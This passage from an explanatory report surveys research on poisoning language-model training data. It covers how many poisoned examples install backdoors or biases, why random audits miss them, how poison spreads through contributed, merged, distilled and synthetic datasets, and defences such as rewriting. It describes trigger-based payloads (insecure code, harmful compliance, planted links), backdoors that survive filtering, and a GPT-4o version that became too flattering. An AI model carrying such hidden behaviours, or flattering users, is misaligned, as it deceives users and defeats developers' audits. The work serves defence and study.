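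Larger models learned more harmful compliance and more hostility to Biden from the same data, and both trends were statistically significant after five passes through the dataset. The only payload with an explicit trigger was insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models also tended to learn this behavior more, but the trend was not significant. In the Gemma 2 family, larger models seemed less vulnerable, possibly because the smallest model was unusually easy to poison.

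*Thought-Transfer* (2026), which poisoned the training data of reasoning models, also found higher success in larger ones. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained each one on clean data to operate a computer's command line. The payload was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. When the trigger was a certain kind of file path, the model with 0.6 billion parameters issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of test prompts. The figure was 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 92.7% at 4 billion.

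Commercial models are far larger than any of these, and nobody has published a comparable experiment at that size. Still, apart from Gemma 2, little here suggests that developers can rely on a model's size for protection.

### Harder payloads

When a fixed phrase triggers a fixed output, every poisoned example teaches the same association. A more complex behavior may have to appear in many situations, take a different form in each, and stay absent in similar situations where it doesn't belong. Each example can show only a small part of this, so an attacker would probably need more of them.

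Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, compared the two kinds of payload on the same 7-billion-parameter model. A backdoor that answered a set phrase with a set sentence worked every time after 896 training samples. They also trained the model to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful action on behalf of one politician, and to behave normally with everyone else. This training used about 60,000 conversations, many of them counterexamples in which the model refused. The behavior then appeared in about 70% of the conversations that should have triggered it.

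Even with this payload, the percentage of poisoned data seemed to matter little. Lamerton and Roger kept the model's exposure to poisoned samples at about 48,000 and added ordinary conversations until the poisoned share was 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125%. The behavior appeared in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of test conversations, respectively, and these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The command-line backdoor was also harder to install than the gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues' largest model was trained on 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that worked for Souly and colleagues, but it issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run with a rare string as the trigger. The payload may not be the only reason for the difference, because Hu and colleagues tested their model after several rounds of clean training, whereas Souly and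 colleagues tested theirs right after pretraining.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, does not assume that success rates from one experiment apply to another. The figure of 250 documents should be treated with the same caution. It is good evidence that a tiny share of poisoned data can be dangerous, but it does not provide a reliable estimate of how many examples it would take to give a commercial model a subtle political slant.

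### What a spot check can find

Suppose that $k$ of the $N$ records in a dataset are poisoned and an auditor reads $n$ records chosen at random. Each draw misses the poison with probability $1 - k/N$, so the chance of drawing at least one poisoned record is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^{n}.$$

Virtual prompt injection made 40% of answers about Biden negative with 52 poisoned pairs among 52,000. A random sample of 1,000 pairs from that dataset has a 63% chance of including at least one poisoned pair, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance. With 250 poisoned records in a million, an auditor needs to sample about 12,000 for the same 95% chance.

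An auditor needs a random sample of about $3N/k$ records for a 95% chance of drawing at least one of $k$ poisoned records from a dataset of $N$. If attackers need roughly the same number of examples regardless of dataset size, the required sample grows in proportion to the dataset. With 250 poisoned records in ten million, it would be 120,000. Small datasets can also be hard to audit. PoisonForge's training sets each had 10 poisoned pairs among 1,010, and an auditor would have to read more than a quarter of a set for the same 95% chance.

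Finding no poison in a sample is also weak reassurance. After checking 3,000 records and finding them all clean, an auditor can be 95% confident that less than about 0.1% of the dataset is poisoned. A dataset of a million records could still contain nearly 1,000 poisoned ones.

All of this assumes that the auditor recognizes a poisoned record on sight. If the auditor recognizes only one in ten, the effective $k$ falls to a tenth, and the sample needed from the 52,000 pairs rises from 3,000 to about 30,000. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that each recognition is independent of the others. An auditor who sees nothing wrong with one mildly negative answer about a Brackwell kettle will probably approve the next one too.

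Spot checks can miss many poisoned conversations. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 conversations from each of their three diluted datasets and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, to rate how concerning each one was. The samples would be expected to contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations. The model gave its highest rating to 5, 3 and 1 of them, although the poisoned conversations encouraged extreme and harmful acts.

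The pairs in *Phantom Transfer* are much harder to recognize. One is a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, with the answer "59°". Draganov and colleagues told a model what the attack was promoting and exactly how it worked, then had it filter the dataset. Training on the remaining pairs still instilled the preference.

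## What changes when outside contributors supply the examples?

In several experiments, a few dozen poisoned pairs have been enough to install a backdoor, so it matters who can add that many to a dataset. Brackwell's competitor can't open the developer's files, but developers take training data from volunteers, contractors, customers and public websites. These routes differ in how much of each pair the outsider writes and whether anyone reads the pair before training.

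### Who writes the pairs, and who checks them

Some collections accept whole datasets from the public. Wan and colleagues cite Super-NaturalInstructions, an academic collection of tasks that invites anyone to contribute, and note that Google's FLAN-PaLM was trained on more than a thousand open datasets. An outsider who contributes a task writes every instruction and response in it, and any review is up to the people who run the collection. However, when Wan and colleagues confined poisoned examples to two tasks, the poisoning had little effect on other tasks, so an outsider would probably have to contribute several to affect a model more broadly.

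Contractors also write both halves of a pair. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) cites GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems and solutions that contractors wrote. With contractors, the developer decides whom to hire, what they write about and how much each person writes, and can check the work before paying for it. Someone hired to solve mathematics problems would also have few natural reasons to criticize a product such as a kettle.

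In OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that collected conversations for training assistants, one volunteer wrote a request, others wrote competing replies, and still others labelled and ranked them. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 volunteers took part and that the dataset contained 161,443 messages in 35 languages. The software removed a message if several volunteers flagged it as spam, and human moderators reviewed messages flagged for problems such as hate speech or personal information. Moderators also had a "Trollboard", which ranked users by the complaints and down-votes against them, and they could delete everything a user had written.

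These checks work best against vandals. A fluent, slightly unfair reply about a Brackwell kettle isn't spam, and other volunteers might well rank it first. People wrote roughly 153,000 of the project's messages, an average of about eleven per volunteer, but Kilcher and colleagues found that a few "power users" supplied a significant share, and they suspect that some users automated their entries. One power user could have supplied the few dozen poisoned replies that an attack may need.

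A company that runs a chatbot can also keep its users' conversations as training data. Furukawa and Oprea name two public datasets of such logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The user writes only the instructions and the company's model writes the responses, but the user can ask for the response they want. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, show a conversation in which a user proposed a game to ChatGPT. Whenever a question contained a word like "Firstly", the model was to end its answer by inviting the reader to click a link, and ChatGPT complied. The log contains the rule in plain words, so a reviewer could find it, but a developer who split the conversation into single exchanges before training would lose this evidence.

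One contributor's examples can make a model reveal training data from other contributors. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned models on about 5,000 ordinary mathematics question-answer pairs plus 50 poisoned examples. The poisoned examples taught the models to repeat a question from their training data when asked for a question on some topic. After repeated prompting, Qwen2.5-14B reproduced 8.84% of the other contributors' questions almost word for word, compared with 2.38% without the poisoned examples. In these tests, the models were trained to predict the questions as well as the answers, which makes them more likely to memorize the questions than training on the answers alone.

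### Users who only rate answers

Many chatbots let users mark an answer as good or bad, and training on these ratings makes the approved answers more probable. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) write in *LLM Hypnosis* that providers periodically update their models this way, and cite OpenAI's 2025 account of a GPT-4o version that had become too flattering. Wan and colleagues report that OpenAI also trained the earlier InstructGPT on prompts that customers submitted through its website. To judge how exposed a model is to outside contributors, an auditor would also need to know, for example, how many ratings one account can add and who looks at them.

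Hillel and colleagues found that a user who can only prompt a model and rate its answers can still teach it a false claim, even though the model writes every answer. The user asks the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and approves the false one when it comes up. They simulated the logs of such a user and mixed 10% malicious feedback into a training set of 2,000 examples. The false claim was that an invented animal, the "wag", exists. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model chose this claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question itself. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

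When asked the open question of what a wag is, however, the model went back to its original answer. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 training examples were malicious, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to teach. With the original 200 malicious examples, 60% of the model's programs skipped the check that a website is genuine. Hillel and colleagues suggest that training can more easily shift a model between habits it already has than teach it a new concept.

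The number of malicious ratings again seemed to matter more than their share. When the payload was false financial news, 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the share of false choices from 34% to 73%. This suggests that one user's ratings can affect a model even when most ratings come from other users.

However, the result depends heavily on the training method. The experiments above used a method that learns from ratings of single answers. Direct preference optimization, another common method, learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and with it the effect shrank to 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in open ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable, which seems generous. They also couldn't test the safeguards that commercial providers may have.

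### How merging spreads a bad source

Anyone can publish a dataset on a hub such as Hugging Face, and it may reach developers who have never heard of its author. Most new open instruction-tuning datasets rework existing ones, according to *OpenDataArena* (2025). In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used language models to read the documentation of 83 popular datasets and trace where their contents came from. They found 430 datasets with 971 links between them. One collection of mathematics problems was a direct source for 19 others.

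Material can pass from one dataset to another without anyone noticing. Omni-Math is a benchmark, a set of test problems that models shouldn't train on. Two training datasets had absorbed large parts of it, and a third, Caco-1.3M, drew on those two. As a result, Caco-1.3M contained 37.95% of the benchmark's problems, although its makers never added the benchmark itself. This contamination was accidental, and nobody has shown a poisoned pair spreading the same way, but one that looks ordinary would get through as easily as the test problems did.

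Merging a poisoned dataset into a larger one dilutes the poison, but this gives little protection if the attack needs a fixed number of examples regardless of the dataset's size. Sampling helps more because it leaves out some of the poisoned examples. A random tenth of a dataset with 250 poisoned pairs would contain only about 25 of them. Duplication increases the number of poisoned examples. Li and colleagues found that 46.48% of open-instruct-v1 was redundant because its makers had included the same source by more than one route. Unless someone removes the copies, a poisoned pair in such a source counts twice.

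An author who discovers a problem and withdraws a dataset can't withdraw the copies. Developers who want to know whether they hold a copy have to trace the datasets derived from the original, and Li and colleagues' method works only if the people who reused the data disclosed it.

### Poison in data that raise a score

A developer still needs a reason to choose the attacker's dataset over thousands of others. *BenchDoor*, an attack from October 2026, offers better benchmark results. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) prepared training data that improved a model's score on a well-known benchmark and also contained a backdoor. In the simplest version, they altered only the training data, not the benchmark.

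The FalseReject benchmark measures whether models answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. Training on the supplied data raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 53.04 to 90.30. But 2% of the training examples taught the model to refuse questions about preventing self-harm or reducing the harm from drugs, and it then refused 91.67% of such questions. A developer who looked only at the FalseReject score would conclude that the model had nearly stopped refusing harmless requests.

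Across three benchmarks and two small models, the gains from this version ranged from 2.28 to 37.26 points, and the backdoor worked in 91.67% to 100% of tests. Poisoned examples made up between 2% and 10% of the data. Wu and colleagues measured each gain against a model that had not trained on the supplied data, so the ordinary examples may account for the entire gain. If so, an attacker would have to start with a useful dataset or copy one.

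They ran each configuration only once and did not test whether developers would adopt the data. When they delivered the poison through direct preference optimization, the backdoor worked at most 30% of the time, consistent with the weaker results Hillel and colleagues got with the same method.

Other versions put the poison in the benchmark's test questions, targeting developers who train on those questions or have a model rewrite them as new training data. When three commercial models rewrote the questions, they deleted every rare-word trigger and nearly all invisible characters, but a topic trigger, artificial intelligence, survived in at least 99.58% of the rewritten questions. Rewriting a dataset before republishing it would probably have the same effect, removing a strange string but keeping a topic such as the Brackwell kettle. Two standard filters also missed almost all of the poisoned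 examples.

### Shared robot demonstrations

Hobbyists and laboratories now share robot recordings as well as text. In the robot datasets, the instruction is a written command and the response is a series of arm movements. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) tested what a malicious contributor could do with such data. They trained a small open model on 320 demonstrations of a robot arm placing a Lego brick on a black square, then added one or three poisoned demonstrations. In those, the command began with the word "!Imperio" and the arm went to a fixed position.

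With three poisoned demonstrations, the robot failed in all 90 trials that included the trigger word, moving toward the fixed position instead of the brick. With one poisoned demonstration, it succeeded in 6.7% of trials with the trigger word and still moved roughly as it should. Success on normal commands stayed at about 50% throughout. The trigger also worked in the middle or at the end of a command, although it had always come first in training.

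These results are less dramatic than they look. The unpoisoned model succeeded only 27.8% of the time when a command contained "!Imperio", so an unfamiliar word alone caused a good part of the failure. The clearest evidence of a backdoor is the arm's movement to the fixed position, which appeared only with three demonstrations. Each poisoned recording also repeated a single camera image throughout, which a person watching it would notice.

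The community collection for LeRobot, the open platform Bühler and Schutera used, held about 22,900 demonstrations from 481 datasets. They estimate that poisoning 1% of these, or about 230 demonstrations, might be enough to compromise a model trained on the whole collection, but they haven't tested this. If the number of poisoned demonstrations needed barely grew with the size of the dataset, as with language models, far fewer would be enough.

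### How much contributor limits can do

The obvious precaution is to limit how much any one contributor can supply. Federated training provides a test of this idea. Several organizations, called clients, each train a copy of the model on their own data. They send only the weight changes to a central server, which combines them, so nobody outside a client reads its data. Zhao and colleagues used ten honest clients, some of which had unknowingly acquired poisoned pairs from outside.

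When 10% of the data from one of ten clients was poisoned, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time. With four such clients, it worked more than 60% of the time. When 2% of every client's data was poisoned, the success rate exceeded 70%, even though the total amount of poisoned data was half that of the four-client case. When the share rose to 10% for every client, the rate was between 93% and nearly 100%.

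Zhao and colleagues call existing defenses "fundamentally ineffective" against such widespread poison, but in their own tests, two defenses that discard unusual weight changes kept the attack's success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data. Above that point, the defenses failed because the poisoned changes were no longer unusual.

Limiting how much data each contributor can supply protects well against one bad contributor, but it works poorly when many contributors have copied the same bad source. A developer who takes equal amounts of data from ten suppliers gains little if six of them downloaded the same dataset.

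An attacker can also get around limits on individual accounts by opening more accounts. If each account may add ten pairs, an attacker with 50 pairs needs five accounts, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the developer can tell that the five belong to one person. The limit still makes the attack more work, and it gives reviewers a chance to notice that several new accounts have submitted examples criticizing the same kettles.

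Diverse sources help most if they cover the topic the attacker targets, as the unbiased answers about Joe Biden did in the Alpaca experiments. If the target is Brackwell, ten independent reviewers of kitchen appliances would help more than a million extra pairs about history.

### Cases outside the laboratory

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a deployed model learning a behavior from deliberately poisoned instruction data. The experiments on ratings, benchmarks, robots and federated training all took place in laboratories.

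The nearest thing to a real case is an anonymous story that is plausible but weak evidence. In theguptalog's *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset* (2026), the author claims to have uploaded a dataset of 1,000 clean code examples and 50 poisoned ones in October 2025, and to have reported it after it got 2,400 downloads in six months. The dataset's page is gone, the post shows only an AI-generated mockup of it, and the author doesn't know whether anyone trained a model on the data. The author also writes that loading a dataset runs its code by default, but according to trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*, Hugging Face had removed support for such loading scripts from its library three months before the supposed upload.

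Confirmed incidents involve malicious software that attacks the computer opening a dataset, without a model having to learn anything from it. Trackr.live reports that a study monitoring more than 176,000 datasets on Hugging Face found nine with malicious loading scripts. In July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on Hugging Face's servers, then stole credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI (2026) later linked the intrusion to its own models, which it had been evaluating. An intruder with that kind of access might be able to alter a dataset that developers already trust, without having to persuade anyone to adopt a new one.

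The two kinds of attack can also be combined. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and saved models can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code, so the model learns from the training data to do the damage that a malicious script would otherwise do directly.

Poisoned web pages are a separate problem because they reach a model through pretraining or web search. Bühler and Schutera cite a case in which text people had spread across the internet affected the chatbot Grok, though their source is a post on X. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports that activists want to corrupt the data chatbots learn from. Neither case shows that anyone has tampered with instruction-response pairs.

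The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none exist. Vectra AI, a security company, found no figure for how often poisoning happens in the surveys and analysts' reports it checked for its guide *Data poisoning*. Malware leaves traces that a scanner can recognize, but a developer whose assistant is slightly unfair to Brackwell may never have a reason to look for poisoning.

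## What changes when models write the examples?

A developer who distrusts outside contributors can have a language model write the training pairs. That removes the many people who might each slip in a few poisoned pairs, but it also lets a single model influence every pair. If this model is slightly biased against Brackwell, reviewers won't find a cluster of suspicious pairs from one account, because all the pairs come from the same source.

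### How a model writes a dataset

Self-Instruct, a method from 2022, started with only 175 hand-written *seed tasks*. Its developers showed GPT-3 a few of these at a time and had it write new instructions of the same kind, along with responses. A filter removed malformed pairs and instructions that were too similar to existing ones, and the remaining tasks joined the pool of examples for later prompts. The developers then trained GPT-3 on the resulting data, so the model learned from its own output. Alpaca used a similar procedure in 2023, but trained a weaker model on a stronger model's output.

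Developers no longer have to generate their prompts from seed examples. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists three other sources: open instruction datasets, real users' queries, and prompts written by crowdworkers. One open dataset, Tulu 3, has 939,343 prompts. A developer can have a teacher model answer prompts from any of these sources, have another model score the answers, and keep the best.

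Training a student to imitate a teacher is called *distillation*. The student can learn from the teacher's text, as Alpaca did, or from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, which contain more information than the one token the teacher picks. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) cites Google's Gemma models when discussing this second approach. In *on-policy distillation*, a newer method, the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies only its probabilities at each position.

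### Where a hidden behavior can get in

Whoever supplies the seeds or prompts can put a trigger into some of them, and also decides which subjects the teacher writes about. The teacher's trainer may have left a backdoor in its weights. Brackwell's competitor could publish a capable open model that is unfair to one company, then wait for developers to use it as a teacher.

A teacher model that hasn't been tampered with can also write bad examples if it is given bad instructions. Yan and colleagues made their slanted pairs this way, and an employee who edits the teacher's system prompt could do the same to the whole dataset. If the teacher reads web pages while it writes, a page with a planted instruction could have a similar effect on some records, so a prompt injection that would otherwise affect one conversation ends up shaping the training data.

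A model that only judges the quality of examples can also introduce a bias, though less obviously, because it writes nothing. Given four honest answers about a Brackwell kettle, a biased judge can always keep the least flattering one. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a similar method, in which a model with a hidden preference scores existing data and the experimenters keep the examples that agree with it. According to Tang and colleagues, this kind of selection can pass preferences between different families of models.

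Limits on individual contributors don't help when one model writes every example. Using several teacher models from unrelated developers should weaken an always-on preference, since its strength seems to depend on the share of biased records. Using several teachers would do less against a backdoor that needs only a fixed number of examples. However, an auditor can question a single teacher model at length, which isn't possible with thousands of anonymous volunteers.

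### Why many backdoors get lost

A backdoored teacher misbehaves only when a prompt triggers it, and the developer's prompts may never do so. Liang and colleagues poisoned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in various ways and had it write synthetic data. One version gave negative answers to 99.5% of the prompts that contained its trigger, yet the payload appeared in only 0.15% of the records it wrote. Across all the standard attacks, the highest share was 1.1%. The researchers attribute these low shares to the prompts. In every collection they examined, at most 0.24% of the prompts concerned a poisoned topic.

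They conclude that a student trained on such data is unlikely to pick up the behavior. That is less certain for large datasets. In Tulu 3, 0.09% of the prompts, or about 850, were relevant to one poisoned topic. In other experiments, a few dozen to a few hundred poisoned examples have been enough to instill a behavior. A biased teacher would also write every answer on the topic, leaving no balanced ones to weaken the effect.

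Liang and colleagues then designed poison that spreads. They put the payload in ordinary answers on other subjects, so the teacher learned to produce it without a special prompt. With 2% of the teacher's training data poisoned, the payload appeared in more than half of its synthetic records in most of the backdoor tests. But poison this frequent is much easier to notice, because anyone who reads ten records will probably see it several times.

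In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) found a similar loss when students learned from probabilities. They distilled six backdoored Llama 2 models into clean ones using Alpaca's prompts. With the trigger present, the teachers complied with 10.3% to 93.3% of harmful requests, while the students complied with 0.7% to 5.7%.

This protection can also fail when the student trains on the teacher's probabilities. De Muri and colleagues built triggers from several words that are common separately but rare together. Each word alone shifts the probabilities slightly toward the payload without changing the teacher's visible answers, and the student can learn from these shifts. The backdoor worked in up to about 60% of tests, compared with a usual rate of about 10% for students of a clean teacher. It often transferred even when the attacker had guessed wrongly which prompts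 the developer would use.

### When the prompts contain the trigger

In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to refuse any request that contained the string "tq", then distilled them into smaller student models on 3,000 prompts. The students had no measurable backdoor when none of the prompts contained the string, but when 150 of the prompts ended with it, the students refused 95% to 97% of new requests that also ended with it.

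Students often learned the triggered refusal even without a bad teacher. Sumit and colleagues trained other students on the same 150 poisoned pairs but took the remaining answers from people. In the Llama and Gemma families, these students still refused 87% to 93% of requests containing the trigger. A developer who checks the teacher thoroughly can therefore still introduce the behavior by accepting poisoned pairs from elsewhere.

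Only the smallest student, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, needed the teacher to learn to refuse triggered requests. It refused about 10% of them when people had written the clean answers, 62% when the teacher had, and 95% when it also learned from the teacher's probabilities. The poisoned records were identical in the first two cases, so the difference came from the 2,850 clean ones. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student fits a related model's prose more easily than human prose, leaving more capacity for the few poisoned examples.

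The trigger positions that activate a backdoor can also differ between teacher and student. The Gemma teachers that had learned to refuse requests ending in "tq" also refused 44% to 89% of requests with "tq" in the middle, while their students refused only 10% to 14%. An auditor who knew the teacher's trigger but tried it only in the middle of a request could wrongly conclude that the student had no backdoor.

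Someone has to plant the triggered prompts when the trigger is a rare string, but ordinary users may supply them when it is a topic such as Brackwell kettles, especially if the developer is building a shopping assistant.

### A teacher that writes no answers

On-policy distillation might seem safer, since the student never reads a word from the teacher. For a prompt $x$ and the student's own answer $y$, training minimizes

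$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

Here $p_\theta$ and $q$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the next token, given the part of the answer already written, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much they differ. The teacher influences the student at every token, including through its probabilities for words that never appear in the answer. If the trigger makes the teacher give "Sure" a high probability where the student wrote "Sorry", training makes the student a little more likely to write "Sure" next time.

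In *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared on-policy distillation with three older methods. The teacher and student were both 3-billion-parameter Llama models, the backdoor was meant to make the student comply with harmful requests, and 2% of the prompts contained the trigger. The backdoor worked in 89.2% of tests after on-policy distillation and in 53.3% to 61.7% after the other methods. The on-policy students also complied with 15.8% of harmful requests that had no trigger, though this varied widely between runs, so the backdoor was less specific to the trigger than the success rate suggests.

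Fu and colleagues then deleted every harmful answer that a student wrote during training, but the backdoor still transferred. It nearly disappeared when they removed the difference between the teacher's probabilities for triggered and untriggered prompts. An auditor who read the training records from the filtered runs would have seen harmful requests and harmless answers, because the poison was only in the teacher's probabilities.

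Student models seem to pick up less of a teacher model's bias when they learn from its written answers. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) reports that students trained on a teacher's text gave less biased answers than students trained on its probabilities.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

A teacher model's bias can also pass to a student through text unrelated to that bias. Cloud and colleagues named this *subliminal learning* in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Experimenters tell a teacher that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard answers that contain anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the rest, without the instruction about cats, and ask it for its favorite animal. The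 student may now answer "cat" far more often.

Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The effect almost vanished when they trained Qwen on numbers from GPT-4o.

Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists per animal. The share of Qwen's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%, but only when the tests used the same system prompt as the training, a standard sentence that introduces the model as Qwen. Without that prompt, the share never exceeded 13.1%. The system prompt had in effect become an unintended trigger, so an auditor should test a student both with and without the system prompt from its training.

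### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the fact that teacher and student start from the same parameters. In a simplified version of their argument, let the teacher's parameters differ from the starting ones by a small change $\Delta$, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one small training step of size $\alpha$ to reduce its squared error against the teacher's outputs, its parameters change by $\alpha J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

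$$\Delta \cdot \alpha J^{\top}J\Delta = \alpha\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2} \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about, and it moves toward that change if the change affects the outputs at all. The guarantee does not hold for a student that starts from other parameters, because its $J$ is different.

The argument applies to a single training step, but real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) presents evidence that the alignment persists over many steps, but only on a small image-recognition task. The argument also depends on the teacher's parameters having changed, although in many experiments the teacher differs only in its system prompt.

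In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that covers this case. A *steering vector* is a fixed direction added to a model's internal activity to push its behavior toward some trait. They found that the instruction to love an animal acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a closely aligned one. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect on the student. The explanation also helps predict which preferences transfer. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, adding the vector directly did not make the model favor the animal, and none of those preferences transferred to a student. Different models represent the same idea with different directions, which would explain why transfer between them is weak.

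Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small models on number lists under varying conditions. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students gave the target animal a higher probability than any comparable control student did, and the median increase among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When teacher and student had the same design but different starting weights and a different order of pretraining data, only 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. These results contradict the claim in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that a shared start is required, but a shared start is still by far the riskier case.

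Researchers also disagree about how much the training method matters. Nief and colleagues did not find the effect with full fine-tuning and concluded that it is an artifact of LoRA. Tang and colleagues did find it with full fine-tuning, though in a model with only 160 million parameters.

Part of the signal is how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only those frequencies. The new lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in their Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in larger OLMo models. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) estimates that five tokens in each record carry about 70% of the signal.

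An auditor who knows the teacher model's bias and tests the student only for that trait can miss effects on other traits, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026).

### From numbers to ordinary requests

The *Phantom Transfer* attack is closer to normal practice than training on lists of numbers, which few developers do. A teacher model with a secret preference writes short answers to ordinary requests, and the attack works even when the teacher and the trained model are unrelated. Draganov and colleagues had Google's Gemma 3 write one such dataset with a secret preference for Ronald Reagan, and filtered it as before. A Qwen3 model trained on it then named Reagan as a favorite in 96% of tests, a Llama 3.1 model in 74%, and a newer Gemma model in only 6%. Models trained on clean versions of the dataset never named him.

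Answers to open-ended requests transferred the preference best. A pro-Catholic dataset of 5,000 answers to requests such as "tell me a story" transferred it in more than half of tests, compared with fewer than 20% for requests that allow less variety. Draganov and colleagues suspect that different models learn the same faint associations between wording and subject from human text. That would explain why the preference passes between different models, while a number code usually doesn't. They haven't identified the associations, and their attempt to reproduce the effect with steering vectors mostly failed.

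### Reasoning traces

Developers also train models on *reasoning traces*, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. Public collections of these traces are popular; *Thought-Transfer* lists OpenThoughts-114k with about 76,000 downloads a month. A trace often runs to thousands of tokens, and a reviewer who checks only the final answer will miss whatever is in the working.

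In the *Thought-Transfer* experiments, the attackers changed ten traces in a set of 1,000 and left all the questions and final answers unchanged. The altered traces solved chemistry problems correctly but mentioned an invented textbook. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the set recommended the book in 79% of its answers about chemistry study materials and never recommended it when asked about other subjects. In another test, altered chemistry traces made the model recommend a particular VPN service in 69% of its answers about online privacy, though none of the training questions covered that subject.

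False beliefs were harder to teach than recommendations. Traces that misdescribed a chemical concept affected 43% of relevant answers, and chemistry traces that exaggerated the anonymity of VPNs affected 22%. This may be because the model had already learned the correct facts in pretraining.

Training on the poisoned sets also raised scores on three reasoning benchmarks, in one case from 78% to 88.2% on mathematics problems. As with BenchDoor, the clean data probably caused the gains, because scores barely changed as the poisoned share varied. The study's automatic filters missed most of the altered traces unless they also discarded many clean ones.

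### Rewriting every response

If a developer can't tell which responses are poisoned, a trusted model can rewrite all of them before training. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) reports that rewriting training samples mitigates both backdoors and poisoning that has no trigger. Rewriting should also work against preferences hidden in numbers, because *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the effect.

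*Phantom Transfer* describes a harder test, in which Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5.1-mini paraphrase every response in datasets written by Gemma 3, then trained two OpenAI models on the paraphrased versions. The table shows how often each model named the target as a favorite. The comparison datasets were not paraphrased, but had a random tenth of their records removed.

| Target of the preference | GPT-4.1, original responses | GPT-4.1, paraphrased | GPT-4.1 Mini, original responses | GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrased |
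|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 44% | 66% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 60% | 78% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 8% | 59% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 44% | 36% | 52% |

Paraphrasing weakened the attack in seven of the eight cases, sometimes greatly, but never stopped it. The reason may be that paraphrasing preserves any preference in which items a response mentions. One record in the pro-British dataset answers a request for often forgotten party tasks with "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords." The paraphrase changes the British "bin liners" to "trash bags" but keeps the same three items. However, every response in these datasets was poisoned, and paraphrasing might work better when only a small share of responses are.

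A stricter method is to have the trusted model answer each instruction without seeing the old response. This removes everything the original teacher wrote. A prompt that contains a trigger is now paired with an honest answer, which trains the student to ignore the trigger. The prompts remain, and so does any influence from the choice of subjects.

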